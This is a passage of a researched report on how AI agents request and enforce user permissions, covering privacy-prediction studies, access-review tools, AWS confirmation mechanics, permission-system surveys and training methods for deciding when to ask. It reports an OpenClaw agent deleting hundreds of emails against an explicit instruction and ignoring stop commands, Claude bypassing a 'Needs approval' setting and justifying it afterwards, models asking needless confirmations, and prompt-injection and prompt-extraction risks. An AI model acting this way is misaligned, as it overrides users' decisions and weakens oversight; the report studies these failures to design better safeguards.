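To collect decisions for their assistant to learn from, Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training an assistant and say which data it could share with which tools, such as their bank details with a tax tool. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or they could answer yes or no for that occasion only, in which case the assistant would ask again next time.

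The prediction combines two methods. In the first, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, predicts the user's next decision from their past decisions and a description of them, including their age, education and attitude to privacy. The second, collaborative filtering, is commonly used to recommend films and predicts a person's choice from the choices of people who have decided similarly so far. It can't handle a kind of data that nobody has made a decision about yet, whereas a language model can at least make an informed guess.

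Wu and colleagues give the filter's most confident predictions to the language model as additional examples. Including the less confident ones made the results worse. The language model tends to follow the filter even when the filter is wrong, so if the filter matches a user poorly with other users, the final decision can also be wrong.

| Setting | Accuracy | Share the model decides | Share left to the user |
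|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Decisions from 1–4 past queries | 77.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Full history (4–16 past queries) | 85.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Full history, high confidence only | 94.4% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

A query here is a task that the user gives the assistant, and one task may involve several pieces of data. The first few queries improve accuracy the most, with one to four of them raising it by 10.8 percentage points.

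The 94.4 per cent accuracy covers only the requests the model settles, about 26 in every 100. It would get one or two of those wrong and leave the other 74 to the user. If it settled all 100, it would get about 15 wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that an assistant can substantially reduce the number of decisions users make, but at this threshold the reduction is modest.

The accuracy figures also need a baseline. Wu and colleagues tested the assistant only on "always" and "never" answers, and 69 per cent of those were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been 69 per cent accurate. Without any history, the model was less accurate than that, but it refused about 69 per cent of the sharing that users had ruled out, whereas the program would have refused none. With a full history, and taking the user's own answer as the standard, the assistant has a catch rate of about 85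 per cent and a false-block rate of about 15 per cent.

Leaving out the one-time answers makes the test easier in another way. On average, participants chose "always" or "never" for only about 45 per cent of requests. For the rest they wanted the assistant to ask again, and nobody knows how well it would recognise those cases.

The assistant was least accurate about the kinds of data for which mistakes matter most. It was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, on which most people agree, but only 59 per cent of the time about payment details and 71 per cent about driving licence numbers. In most of these errors, it withheld data that the user would have shared, so the errors reduced convenience more than privacy. Wu and colleagues suggest excluding the most contested kinds of data from automatic decisions and setting separate thresholds for different users or areas of life.

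Accuracy varied just as much between users. The model's predictions were perfect for 13 per cent of them, while the fifth with the lowest accuracy averaged 70 per cent. One participant readily shared data about travel and health but not about shopping and finance, and the model predicted this person's choices correctly only 49 per cent of the time.

Groschupp and colleagues also tried adding eight of each participant's past decisions to the privacy statement they gave GPT-4o, but agreement fell by about one point. Wrong grants became 5 to 7 points less common and wrong refusals 7 to 8 points more common, so the examples mainly made the model stricter. Wu and colleagues may have seen a better result because they kept only firm answers, which are probably easier to predict.

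### Access reviews in companies

Companies face a similar problem with access they have already granted. In an access review, a manager or group owner goes through a list of people and confirms or removes each one's access. Microsoft says these reviews are often a "checkbox exercise", in which reviewers approve everything because the lists are long and give little context. Bawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, announced a public preview of an agent to help with such reviews in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access.

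The Access Review Agent recommended approval or removal for each person on the list. According to Microsoft's documentation, it considered whether the person had signed in, whether they had left the company or recently changed jobs within it, and how closely they were affiliated with others who had the same access. It also used earlier reviews and, in some cases, how the person had obtained the access.

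A fixed scoring formula, not the language model, produced the recommendation. The model then turned the evidence into a written justification and discussed it with the reviewer in Microsoft Teams, a chat program. The reviewer made every final decision, which the system recorded under their identity.

The agent made recommendations but didn't decide the clear cases itself and refer only the doubtful ones, so the reviewer still had to go through the whole list. It could save a conscientious reviewer some research, but a reviewer in a hurry could accept every recommendation as easily as approve every name. It also could not review roles on cloud resources or in Entra itself, which are the closest equivalents of the administrator role in the billing incident.

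After hearing from customers who had tried the preview, Microsoft announced that it would not put the agent into general release and would remove it on 27 March 2026. It said it would use what it had learned to improve ordinary access reviews.

Microsoft's recommendations in those ordinary reviews are simpler. The system recommends removing anyone who has not signed in for 30 days. It can also recommend removing people who are far from the rest of a group in the company's reporting structure. In Microsoft's example, the system recommends removing Phil, who works in the personal care division, from a group whose other members all work in cosmetics.

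Neither rule measures whether the person needs the access. Phil might need it for a joint project. An employee on parental leave will fail the 30-day test, while someone who changed duties last year but still signs in every morning will pass it. The recommendations can help a reviewer who knows these people, but using them in place of that reviewer is riskier.

Other companies sell similar products. Veza had an access-review agent in early access in February 2026 and promised that it "eliminates reviewer fatigue", as Help Net Security reported in *Veza expands platform with AI Access Agents for enterprise identity governance* (2026). Okta has added recommendations to access requests and says they reduce "blind rubber-stamping", according to SC Media's *Identity at machine speed*. SailPoint goes further, with options ranging from removing access with one click to enforcing policy with no person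 involved, as Help Net Security describes in *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* (2026).

These are the makers' own claims, and none gives an error rate. Microsoft's documentation gives no accuracy figures either, and there appears to be no published independent measurement of any of these products. A company that moves from recommendations to automatic enforcement therefore has no outside estimate of how much unneeded access will remain or how many people will lose access they need. It could make its own estimate by comparing the recommendations with careful human decisions before enforcing them automatically.

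### Imagined situations, familiar apps and honest requests

Both permission studies used vignettes, short descriptions of imagined situations. Participants may have been careless because nobody's data was at stake, but they were also paying closer attention to permissions than most people do while using a phone.

Groschupp and colleagues could partly check their results against real behaviour, because 184 participants reported which permissions they had granted on their own phones. In the 472 cases where a participant's phone already allowed the access, participants also allowed it in the study 77 per cent of the time and refused it 23 per cent of the time. The check covers only granted permissions, because Android does not distinguish a permission that the user refused from one that no app ever requested.

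The apps were also among the most popular in the world, so the models had a good deal of information about what each one needs. They are unlikely to have as much about a company's in-house payroll tool. Groschupp and colleagues expect agents to have an advantage here, because a full description of the task gives the model more context than a phone prompt does, but neither study tested this.

The largest gap concerns requests designed to deceive the model. Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps might ask for too much but would not try to manipulate the model, for example by falsely claiming in their description that they need constant access to location. Some models accepted weak justifications even though nobody was trying to fool them, so deliberate attempts would probably succeed more often.

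Wu and colleagues warned participants that tools might be malicious, and a quarter of the questions included data the task did not need. However, they state that most of their analysis uses only the requests for necessary data. If that includes the prediction test, the assistant was never tested on a request for unnecessary data.

A confidence threshold gives little protection against this kind of attack. Text that leads the model to allow a request may also raise its confidence score, and then the software grants access without asking the user.

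## What the confirmation request shows and how the answer is enforced

A confirmation request has to give the person enough information to make a good decision, and the software then has to carry out that decision and nothing else. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a useful example because AWS has documented each step.

### From pause to execution

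AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an assistant that books time off for employees. The agent can look up someone's remaining leave without confirmation because this changes nothing. Booking leave changes a database, so the developer turns on confirmation for the booking function. Confirmation is a setting on the function itself, listed in AWS's *FunctionDefinition* as enabled or disabled, rather than a sentence in the model's instructions.

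Going by AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, an employee's request for three days off would run as follows.

1. The agent decides to call the booking function. Bedrock holds the call and sends the application the function's name, the values the agent has filled in and an identifier for this particular call.
2. The application shows the employee these details, with one button to confirm and another to reject.
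3. The employee answers, and the application returns the answer to Bedrock with the identifier.
4. If the employee confirmed, the function runs. If not, it doesn't, and the agent receives the refusal as context for the rest of the conversation.

According to AWS's *SessionState*, the identifier has to match the one Bedrock issued, so a "yes" to three days of leave should not approve a later call for thirty. Agno's *User Confirmation*, which documents another framework for building agents, describes much the same sequence.

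None of this guarantees that the employee saw the right information. The developer designs the screen in step two and could show every value or just "Book time off?". The function's name can also mislead. No central authority checks that tools offered through the Model Context Protocol do what their names and descriptions suggest (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

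The setting also protects only the functions the developer marked. An agent that can run general commands might be able to change the same database without triggering a confirmation.

### A better request for the billing role

In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. Sending them the raw logs is no better. AWS recommends putting the key factors first and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it.

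The table does this for the billing-role incident, replacing a prompt that consisted only of "Grant billing access" above a long command. The recipient and the narrower role's name are invented.

| What the reviewer needs | What the request shows | Where the software can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | You asked for "read-only billing access" for *cost-reports* | The user's own message |
| Resource and scope | Full administrator role for the entire cloud account. Its holder can change or delete anything and give access to others | The cloud provider's definition of the role |
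| Recipient | *cost-reports*, an account shared by two people in finance | The command and the company directory |
| Duration | No end date | The command |
| Reversibility | You can remove the role later, but you can't recall data that someone has copied | A standard text for role changes |
| Fit with the task | Wider than you asked for. The role *billing viewer* shows costs and changes nothing | A comparison of available roles with the task |
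| Choices | Grant *billing viewer* instead; refuse; grant administrator | The developer's design |

The first five rows need no description from the agent, so the agent can't distort them by misreading the task. The comparison with the task is harder to automate because it requires interpreting "read-only billing access". A model that writes this row could make the same mistake as the agent. Even without this row, the reviewer would see "read-only" a line above "can change or delete anything".

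The improved request leaves out the option to approve similar commands in future, because the agent might try to grant a different role next time.

### Letting the reviewer change the action

With a yes-or-no request, a reviewer who wants the narrower role has to refuse and hope the agent gets it right next time. Bedrock's other pattern, return of control, lets the reviewer correct the action directly. The agent prepares the call but leaves the application to execute it, and the application can first show the call as an editable form. In AWS's example, an employee notices that the requested leave starts on a Sunday and changes the date before submitting.

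Editing can invalidate checks the agent has made. Suppose the employee has five days of leave left and asks for three. The agent checks the balance and hands over the form, and the employee changes the three to 100. The agent's check no longer applies, so the application has to check the new number. Likewise, if a reviewer could pick any role from a list, the cloud system would still need to check that this reviewer may grant it.

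Return of control takes more work to build than confirmation. It also applies to a whole group of functions, whereas a developer can turn on confirmation for a single function.

Both patterns belong to an older AWS service, now called Bedrock Agents Classic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing agents still work. In the recommended replacement, AgentCore, a developer can define an "inline function tool". When the agent calls this tool, the software pauses and passes the call to the developer's code, which AWS describes as the equivalent of return of control. AWS's comparison of the two products lists no equivalent for the yes-or-no setting, so developers who want one will presumably have to build it from inline function tools.

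### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be asleep or in a meeting when the request arrives. In its guidance on human review, AWS recommends a time limit. When it expires, the software notifies a second reviewer, escalates to management or falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, can pause a workflow until a reviewer answers. It issues a token, and a separate approval application shows the reviewer the request and returns the token with the answer. If the time runs out first, the workflow moves to the step the developer has chosen for that case.

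In Bedrock Agents, the developer's own application has to handle the delay. According to AWS's *Agent*, if nobody continues the conversation, the session expires after a period the developer can set from one to 90 minutes, and Bedrock deletes the session's data. The held action then presumably never runs. That is the right outcome if the agent was asking to grant an administrator role, but it could be the wrong one if the agent had found a leaked password and was asking to disable it.

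Other software has run commands without an answer. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can connect to email and other services. In a January 2026 copy of its documentation, *Exec approvals* (2026), OpenClaw by default refused a command that needed approval if the approval window was unavailable. In a later copy, OpenClaw by default runs commands outside the sandbox without asking, and its fallback when no window is available is also to allow them. A user who relied on the earlier default would have to set it explicitly to be sure of keeping it.

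### The agent told to confirm before acting

OpenClaw was also the agent in a much-discussed failure of human confirmation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, let it work on her email. She described what happened in posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced in the blog post *Quoting Summer Yue*.

Yue asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. The screenshots Willison describes show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and killed its processes. The agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails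 without her approval, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software condenses the earlier material. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process.

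This is the most likely explanation, but some doubt remains. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied that it did and had violated the rule. That seems to contradict her account, but her question repeated the rule, so the agent could have agreed without having retained it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also said that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

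Whichever explanation is right, the emails disappeared because nothing outside the model held back the commands. Yan interprets the incident the same way, saying that the instruction was in ordinary language and was not an enforced boundary. A model can lose an instruction, misread it or follow a contrary one hidden in an email. A gate in the software works in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

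OpenClaw appears to have had such a gate already. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), in a copy dated two days before Yue's post, describes a check that lets a command run only if both the policy and a list of allowed commands permit it and, optionally, the user approves it. Yue didn't say how she had configured this check, but it evidently didn't stop the agent's commands. The agent used a command-line program for Gmail, so a gate on a dedicated "delete email" function would have missed these commands too.

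The attempts to stop the agent may have failed for a similar reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop". If so, messages such as "Stop don't do anything" probably went to the model as ordinary text, and the emergency stop was little use to anyone who didn't know the exact wording.

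After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file. According to Tom's Hardware, the file's contents survive compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose the rule, but the rule still works only if the model obeys it. It would have been safer not to let the agent delete mail, since Yue wanted only suggestions and the agent could make those just by reading her mail. OpenClaw can enforce a similar limit on files. According to its *Policy as code*, a read-only session removes the tools for editing and writing files and refuses commands.

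A gate needs a way to recognise which actions to hold. Yan built a gate as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and forwards each call, blocks it or asks the user. A language model labels each tool by its consequences, such as deleting or spending. When the model's confidence is low, the proxy asks the user. On 100 unfamiliar tools, many chosen for being ambiguous or high-stakes, the model's main label agreed with human labels 90 per cent of the time, and its full set of labels agreed 69 per cent of the time.

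Yan's proxy labels the tool and ignores the details of the call, so it would treat the right and wrong billing roles the same. Attackers could also target the model by writing a misleading tool description. AWS advises against relying on a model to classify risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, and recommends fixed rules as the final authority.

### Specifying, deriving and enforcing permissions

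Yue said clearly what she wanted, but her instruction never became a rule that the software could enforce. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and it divides the process into three stages. The user specifies a permission, the system derives an internal rule from it, and the system enforces that rule when the agent acts.

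In the billing case, the user would specify "read-only billing access", the system would derive a rule that allows only the billing viewer role, and the software would check each command against that rule. The administrator role could be granted if the user asked for too much, the system derived the wrong rule, or nothing enforced the right rule.

The table gives the main approaches at each stage, with the number of systems that use them. Some systems use more than one.

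| Stage | Main approaches |
|---|---|
| Specify | Plain language (6); a fixed list of choices, such as "always", "once" and "never" (5); no input from the user (5) |
| Derive | Use the user's rule exactly as given (9); have a model predict a rule from the task or context (7); have a model translate the user's written rule (4) |
| Enforce | Automated checks without AI (12); a model judges compliance (3); the user judges each action (3) |

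The permission assistant designed by Wu and colleagues is one of the systems that predict rules. Roesner is among its authors.

Michael and Roesner identify three common aims. Twelve systems try to save the user work, eleven express their rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforce them deterministically, meaning that the same rule always gives the same result. None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three. The aims are hard to combine because most people struggle to write the formal rules that software can easily apply, and plain-language rules, though easy to write, usually need a model to interpret them. Michael and Roesner still think a system could combine all three, since some already come close.

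Deterministic enforcement doesn't guarantee good decisions. Michael and Roesner count systems that ask the user each time as deterministic, because the software reliably follows the answer. So a system still qualifies even if its user approves everything without looking.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

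### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They set up fresh accounts, gave the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and asked them to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then revoked the access and checked whether it had really ended.

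| Product | What it did | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that a permission covered | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted in a remote browser without permission prompts | Set any permissions for that browser |
| Codex | Asked by default, with automatic review as an option | Turn on automatic review for some tools and not others |
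| Claude chatbot | Asked about some actions and allowed others itself | Turn off this behaviour without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Asked for access to files | Revoke that access within the app for an existing session |

They conclude that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes. Some prompt the user often, which gives them control but takes a lot of their effort. Others leave the decision to a model, and the user can't easily see or change how it decides.

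The clearest example of a hidden decision came from the Claude chatbot. Claude created an email draft without asking, although the setting for creating drafts was "Needs approval". The browser's log listed the call as not requiring approval, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July, but they mention no reply.

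An unsent draft does little harm, and the user had asked for one. But the setting didn't work as its label suggested, and a user couldn't know which other actions Claude would treat the same way. Michael and Roesner attribute the behaviour to an automatic reviewer, but this is less certain because they couldn't inspect Anthropic's software. The log records only that the call went through without approval, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

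In Claude Cowork, access could last longer than a warning implied. A new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session still had its access if the user reopened it. A reviewer who approved access to a folder for one afternoon's work might therefore have granted it for much longer.

Five products from two companies are a small sample, although Michael and Roesner note that Zhang and Wang found similar problems with revoking access in a survey of 18 web agents. Programmers also face a less stark choice between constant prompts and opaque decisions, because they can use standing rules in Claude Code, which was not among the five, and the sandbox in Codex. People who use an agent for email or shopping are less likely to have such controls or to know how to write the rules.

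In August 2026, after the tests, Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, so users who want to approve actions themselves now have to choose a different mode.

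## Training agents to ask with human feedback

Software can hold an action for approval only if someone has written a rule that covers it. In other cases, whether the agent stops to ask depends on the model's judgement, which developers try to improve through training. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards behaviour that people rate more highly. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF emerged for problems that are hard to specify. Deciding when to ask seems to be one of these, because people can often tell that an agent should have checked with them, even if they couldn't have written the rule beforehand.

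### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert describes the basic method as training a model that can follow requests, fitting a reward model to people's preferences, and then optimising the original model against the reward model. Here is how that could work for the billing-role incident.

1. The developer starts with an agent that can already do the work and gives it the task many times in a test cloud account. In some runs, the agent attaches the administrator role and reports that billing access is ready. In others, it points out that this role allows far more than viewing costs and asks whether to look for a narrower one.
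2. Raters see two runs from the same starting point, one that acts and one that asks, and choose the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives each run a score. Fitting adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
4. The agent attempts more tasks, the reward model scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

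RLHF suits this kind of behaviour because it scores complete responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning, usually an earlier stage, trains the model to imitate examples one token at a time. RLHF also teaches the model what to avoid, such as asking a question the user has already answered.

The usual formula for the third step is the Bradley-Terry model. It says that the probability of a rater preferring run A to run B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

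P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If two runs have equal rewards, raters have a 50 per cent probability of preferring either one. If raters choose the run that acts over the run that asks in 70 per cent of comparisons, the reward for the run that acts must be higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Training on this reward makes the agent ask less.

The size of this reduction depends on how far the developer lets the agent move from the original model. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective, so an agent that pursues it too hard can score well but behave badly. Developers limit this by subtracting a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the original model's. A weight, β, sets the penalty's strength.

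In a choice between asking and acting, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the agent's original odds of asking by e^(reward difference / β). The table shows the effect of the 0.85 disadvantage on an agent that originally asked in half its runs.

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of runs in which the trained agent asks |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% |

When β is 1, the share of runs in which the agent asks equals the share of raters who wanted it to ask. With a weaker penalty, the preference of 30 per cent of raters has almost no influence on what the agent does. That may be acceptable for matters of taste, but with access decisions, the minority may be the raters who noticed what the role allowed.

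### How ratings teach the wrong habit

Raters may miss that the role is too powerful, because the run that acts shows this only in the command and ends by reporting that billing access is ready. Suppose that 90 per cent of raters who notice the excessive power prefer the run that asks, but only 20 per cent of those who miss it do. Suppose also that 13.6 per cent notice, the same share as refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's coding study. About 30 per cent of all raters would then prefer asking. The 70–30 split can therefore arise even if nearly everyone who understands the situation wants the agent to ask. With these preferences, most raters would prefer asking only if more than about 43 per cent noticed the excessive power.

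The developer could show raters what the role lets its holder do, which a good confirmation request also includes. If every rater then noticed, raters would prefer asking in 90 per cent of comparisons, and asking would receive about 2.2 more reward than acting.

Impatience also leads raters to favour runs in which the agent acts without asking. A run that stops to ask looks unfinished beside one that has completed the task, and a rater with a long queue may not think about what would have happened after the question. A developer could answer the agent's question and let the run continue, so that raters compare two finished tasks, one that ended with the read-only role and one that ended with the administrator role.

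The developer's instructions also affect which run raters choose. If raters are told to choose the run that completed the task better, many will choose the one that acted without asking. Telling them to choose the run that stayed within what the user authorised gives them a reason to check the role. An instruction to prefer any run that confirms a change to an account would go too far, because raters would reward the agent for asking even when the user had requested that exact role.

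Raters may also be too tolerant of questions because they don't have to keep answering the agent's questions. In the earlier calculation, most of the harm from a trivial question came from making the reviewer less attentive to later ones. A rater comparing two runs sees a single question and has little reason to think about the next twenty.

Some deployed models ask for confirmation too often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests for deceptive behaviour because earlier research had found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The habit may not have come from human ratings, but an agent could learn it from a reward model that gives a high score to anything that looks cautious.

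A reward model can also lose distinctions that raters made. Suppose that 90 of every 100 practice situations are harmless, and raters prefer acting in 80 per cent of comparisons there. In the 10 doubtful situations, they prefer asking in 80 per cent of comparisons. Acting then wins 74 per cent of comparisons overall. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of situation, it favours acting in both, and training reduces asking even in the doubtful ones. To avoid this, a developer needs enough examples of doubtful access decisions, with enough detail for the reward model to distinguish them from harmless ones.

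People also disagree about some requests, as the phone-permission study by Groschupp and colleagues found, and even a good reward model can't resolve these disagreements. If raters are firmly split in half over whether an agent should ask before sharing a location, the reward difference between asking and not asking is zero. Training then doesn't change the agent's behaviour, which suits only some users.

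### A reward written in advance

A developer doesn't need raters if a formula can score each run. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives such a formula for a household robot that can either help a person immediately or first ask what they need. Its main version, ASK-RL, uses reinforcement learning without human comparisons, so it isn't RLHF. The reward depends on whether the robot asks and whether the question was needed, with *c* as the penalty for asking.

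| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robot asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that a question is needed. The average rewards are then:

- asking: *q*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *q*)*c* = *q* − *c*
- not asking: (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

The robot should ask when *q* − *c* is greater than 1 − 2*q*, or equivalently when *q* exceeds (1 + *c*)/3. He and colleagues don't give their value of *c*. If it were 0.2, the threshold would be 0.4, so a robot that estimated a 35 per cent chance of misunderstanding the person should carry on without asking.

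Even with no penalty for asking, the robot should ask only when *q* is above one third, because a needless question earns 0, whereas correctly acting without one earns 1. The formula therefore discourages questions through both the explicit penalty and the reward for acting correctly without asking.

A threshold of 0.4 might be fine for a robot that could bring the wrong cup, but it is far too high for an agent that could grant administrator access. With *c* at 0.2, a missed question leaves the agent 1.8 worse off than asking, and a needless question leaves it 1.2 worse off than acting, so a missed question counts only 1.5 times as much as a needless one.

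A developer could replace the −1 with a larger penalty, −*M*, which would change the threshold to (1 + *c*)/(2 + *M*). With *M* at 20 and *c* still at 0.2, the agent should ask whenever the chance that a question is needed exceeds about 5.5 per cent.

He and colleagues also built ASK-L2D, a version that uses supervised learning. It assigns one penalty to asking and another to acting wrongly without asking. The expected penalty is lowest if the robot asks whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for a mistake is 50 times the penalty for asking, the robot should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 2 per cent. If there is no penalty for asking, it should ask whenever there is any chance of a mistake. This rule is easier to adapt to access decisions because a developer can set the ratio directly.

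With either approach, someone has to determine afterwards whether a question was needed. The PACT simulator has access to what each simulated person wants. For access decisions, a developer could build a test cloud account with tasks whose correct roles are known, then score the agent automatically. The correct roles for real tasks are often unknown, so human judgment would still be useful for deciding which grants were too broad. People also have to choose the penalties, and a wrong choice affects every run.

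### What PACT found

The experiments used ten simulated people in five simulated homes. Trials lasted five or nine days, each with 12 hourly steps. At each step, the robot watched someone start an activity and had to work out what the person was trying to achieve and what help they needed. It could ask about either, up to a daily limit. In the easier version, the robot saw a video of the first of three pick-and-place tasks, along with a written description. In the harder version, it saw only a video of the first of five less structured tasks.

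Robots that could ask generally worked out what people needed better than robots that had to guess, especially in the harder version. But asking more often did not reliably help. One model that received only a prompt with two examples of when to ask was very accurate but asked the most questions. Another, prompted without examples, asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. ASK-RL and ASK-L2D achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions. They often asked more at first and less once they had some history.

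This is good evidence for training a model to ask selectively, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary, since ASK-L2D also did well. The results come as charts, so the size of any difference between the two methods is hard to judge.

Asking does better than guessing partly because of how the experiment is designed. When the robot asks about a goal, the simulated person gives the true answer, which replaces the robot's guess. An agent trained this way could learn that asking makes the next action safe, which is false when the reviewer approves without looking.

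He and colleagues cite an earlier validation in which the simulated people's daily intentions resembled those of real participants more closely than intentions produced by a generic prompt did. But that validation covered only household routines and did not test how people answer questions or how quickly they tire of them.

He and colleagues score each robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. This penalizes questions heavily. A robot that is right 60 per cent of the time without asking questions scores 0.6. If it asks a question at every second step, it must be right 90 per cent of the time to get the same score. A robot that is already right 70 per cent of the time would score lower if it asked that often, even if it then made no mistakes. The score also counts every mistake equally, so it would be a poor measure for an agent whose mistakes range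 from opening the wrong folder to giving away control of an account.

### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

An agent can also ask the reviewer for information that helps it decide, instead of deferring the decision to them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) shows why this can work better. In its example, the right answer depends on two facts, each with two equally likely values. The model knows one fact and a human expert knows the other. Either of them alone is right half the time, so a system that chooses between their answers is also right only half the time. A model that asks the expert for the missing fact can be right every time.

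Access decisions can have the same structure. Suppose a user asks for "billing access" without saying "read-only". The agent can look up what each role allows, while the user knows what the recipient needs to do. If the agent asks the user to approve a particular role, the user has to judge something they may not understand. It is easier for the user to say whether the recipient needs to change payment settings or only see costs, and the agent can then choose the role.

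The method trains one model to decide alone and another to decide with the expert's information. It asks the expert when the extra information should reduce errors the most, up to a fixed number of questions. In tests on synthetic and real classification tasks, it did better than deferring the decision to the expert when the expert could provide more than a bare answer. The method uses supervised learning, not RLHF, and classification doesn't involve planning long tasks or taking irreversible actions. But the result suggests that developers should train agents in what to ask as well as when.

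### How OpenAI trains and tests confirmations

Since releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents ask for confirmation. Operator's training combined supervised learning on specialised data with reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled likely uses and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

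OpenAI then tested the version with safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that required it, a figure OpenAI calls recall. Recall resembles a catch rate, but it measures how often the agent asks rather than how often the reviewer refuses.

Operator also had written instructions on when to ask for confirmation. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained. The instructions required confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, including "managing accounts", but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

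When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a version of o3, it fine-tuned the model on datasets designed to teach it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse, run code and connect to a user's files. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company trained the agent to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, and tested it separately on a few critical actions.

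The table shows the published confirmation rates, with a dash where the system's card gives no figure for that action.

| System and date | All risky actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Editing permissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator (GPT-4o), January 2025 | 92% | – | – | – |
| Operator (o3), May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
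| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% | – |

The figures aren't all comparable. OpenAI used the same test for both versions of Operator, but the ChatGPT agent card lists slightly lower scores for them. OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent's 91 per cent an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. It introduced a new version of the test in March 2026. The general rate on that version has stayed between 91 and 94 per cent for seven models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family, so newer models have not become noticeably better at confirming.

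An agent that asks for confirmation before 93 per cent of risky actions is still likely to miss some in a long job. If it takes 20 risky actions and each has an independent 7 per cent chance of going ahead without confirmation, the chance that at least one does is 77 per cent. The higher rates for financial transactions and important messages are therefore valuable, but they cover only part of what an agent can do.

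### Training a model to follow a policy

Before GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it trains the model to follow a written policy included with its instructions, which contains OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and any rules the developer adds. OpenAI can fix a problem by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model, and a company can make the model ask for confirmation in more or fewer situations. At launch, OpenAI did not let end users adjust the policy.

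This could be a substantial improvement for access control. A company could instruct the agent to ask before it grants any role that can change data, instead of relying on what raters or trainers thought was risky. But the agent could still fail to recognise that a role fits the description, or fail to follow the instruction.

Training may also change one kind of asking without changing another. GPT-5.4 Thinking asked users to confirm risky actions as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, but it asked for much less context in a test of health conversations. OpenAI describes this as a weakness when information may be missing. A good confirmation rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ask about an ambiguous request.

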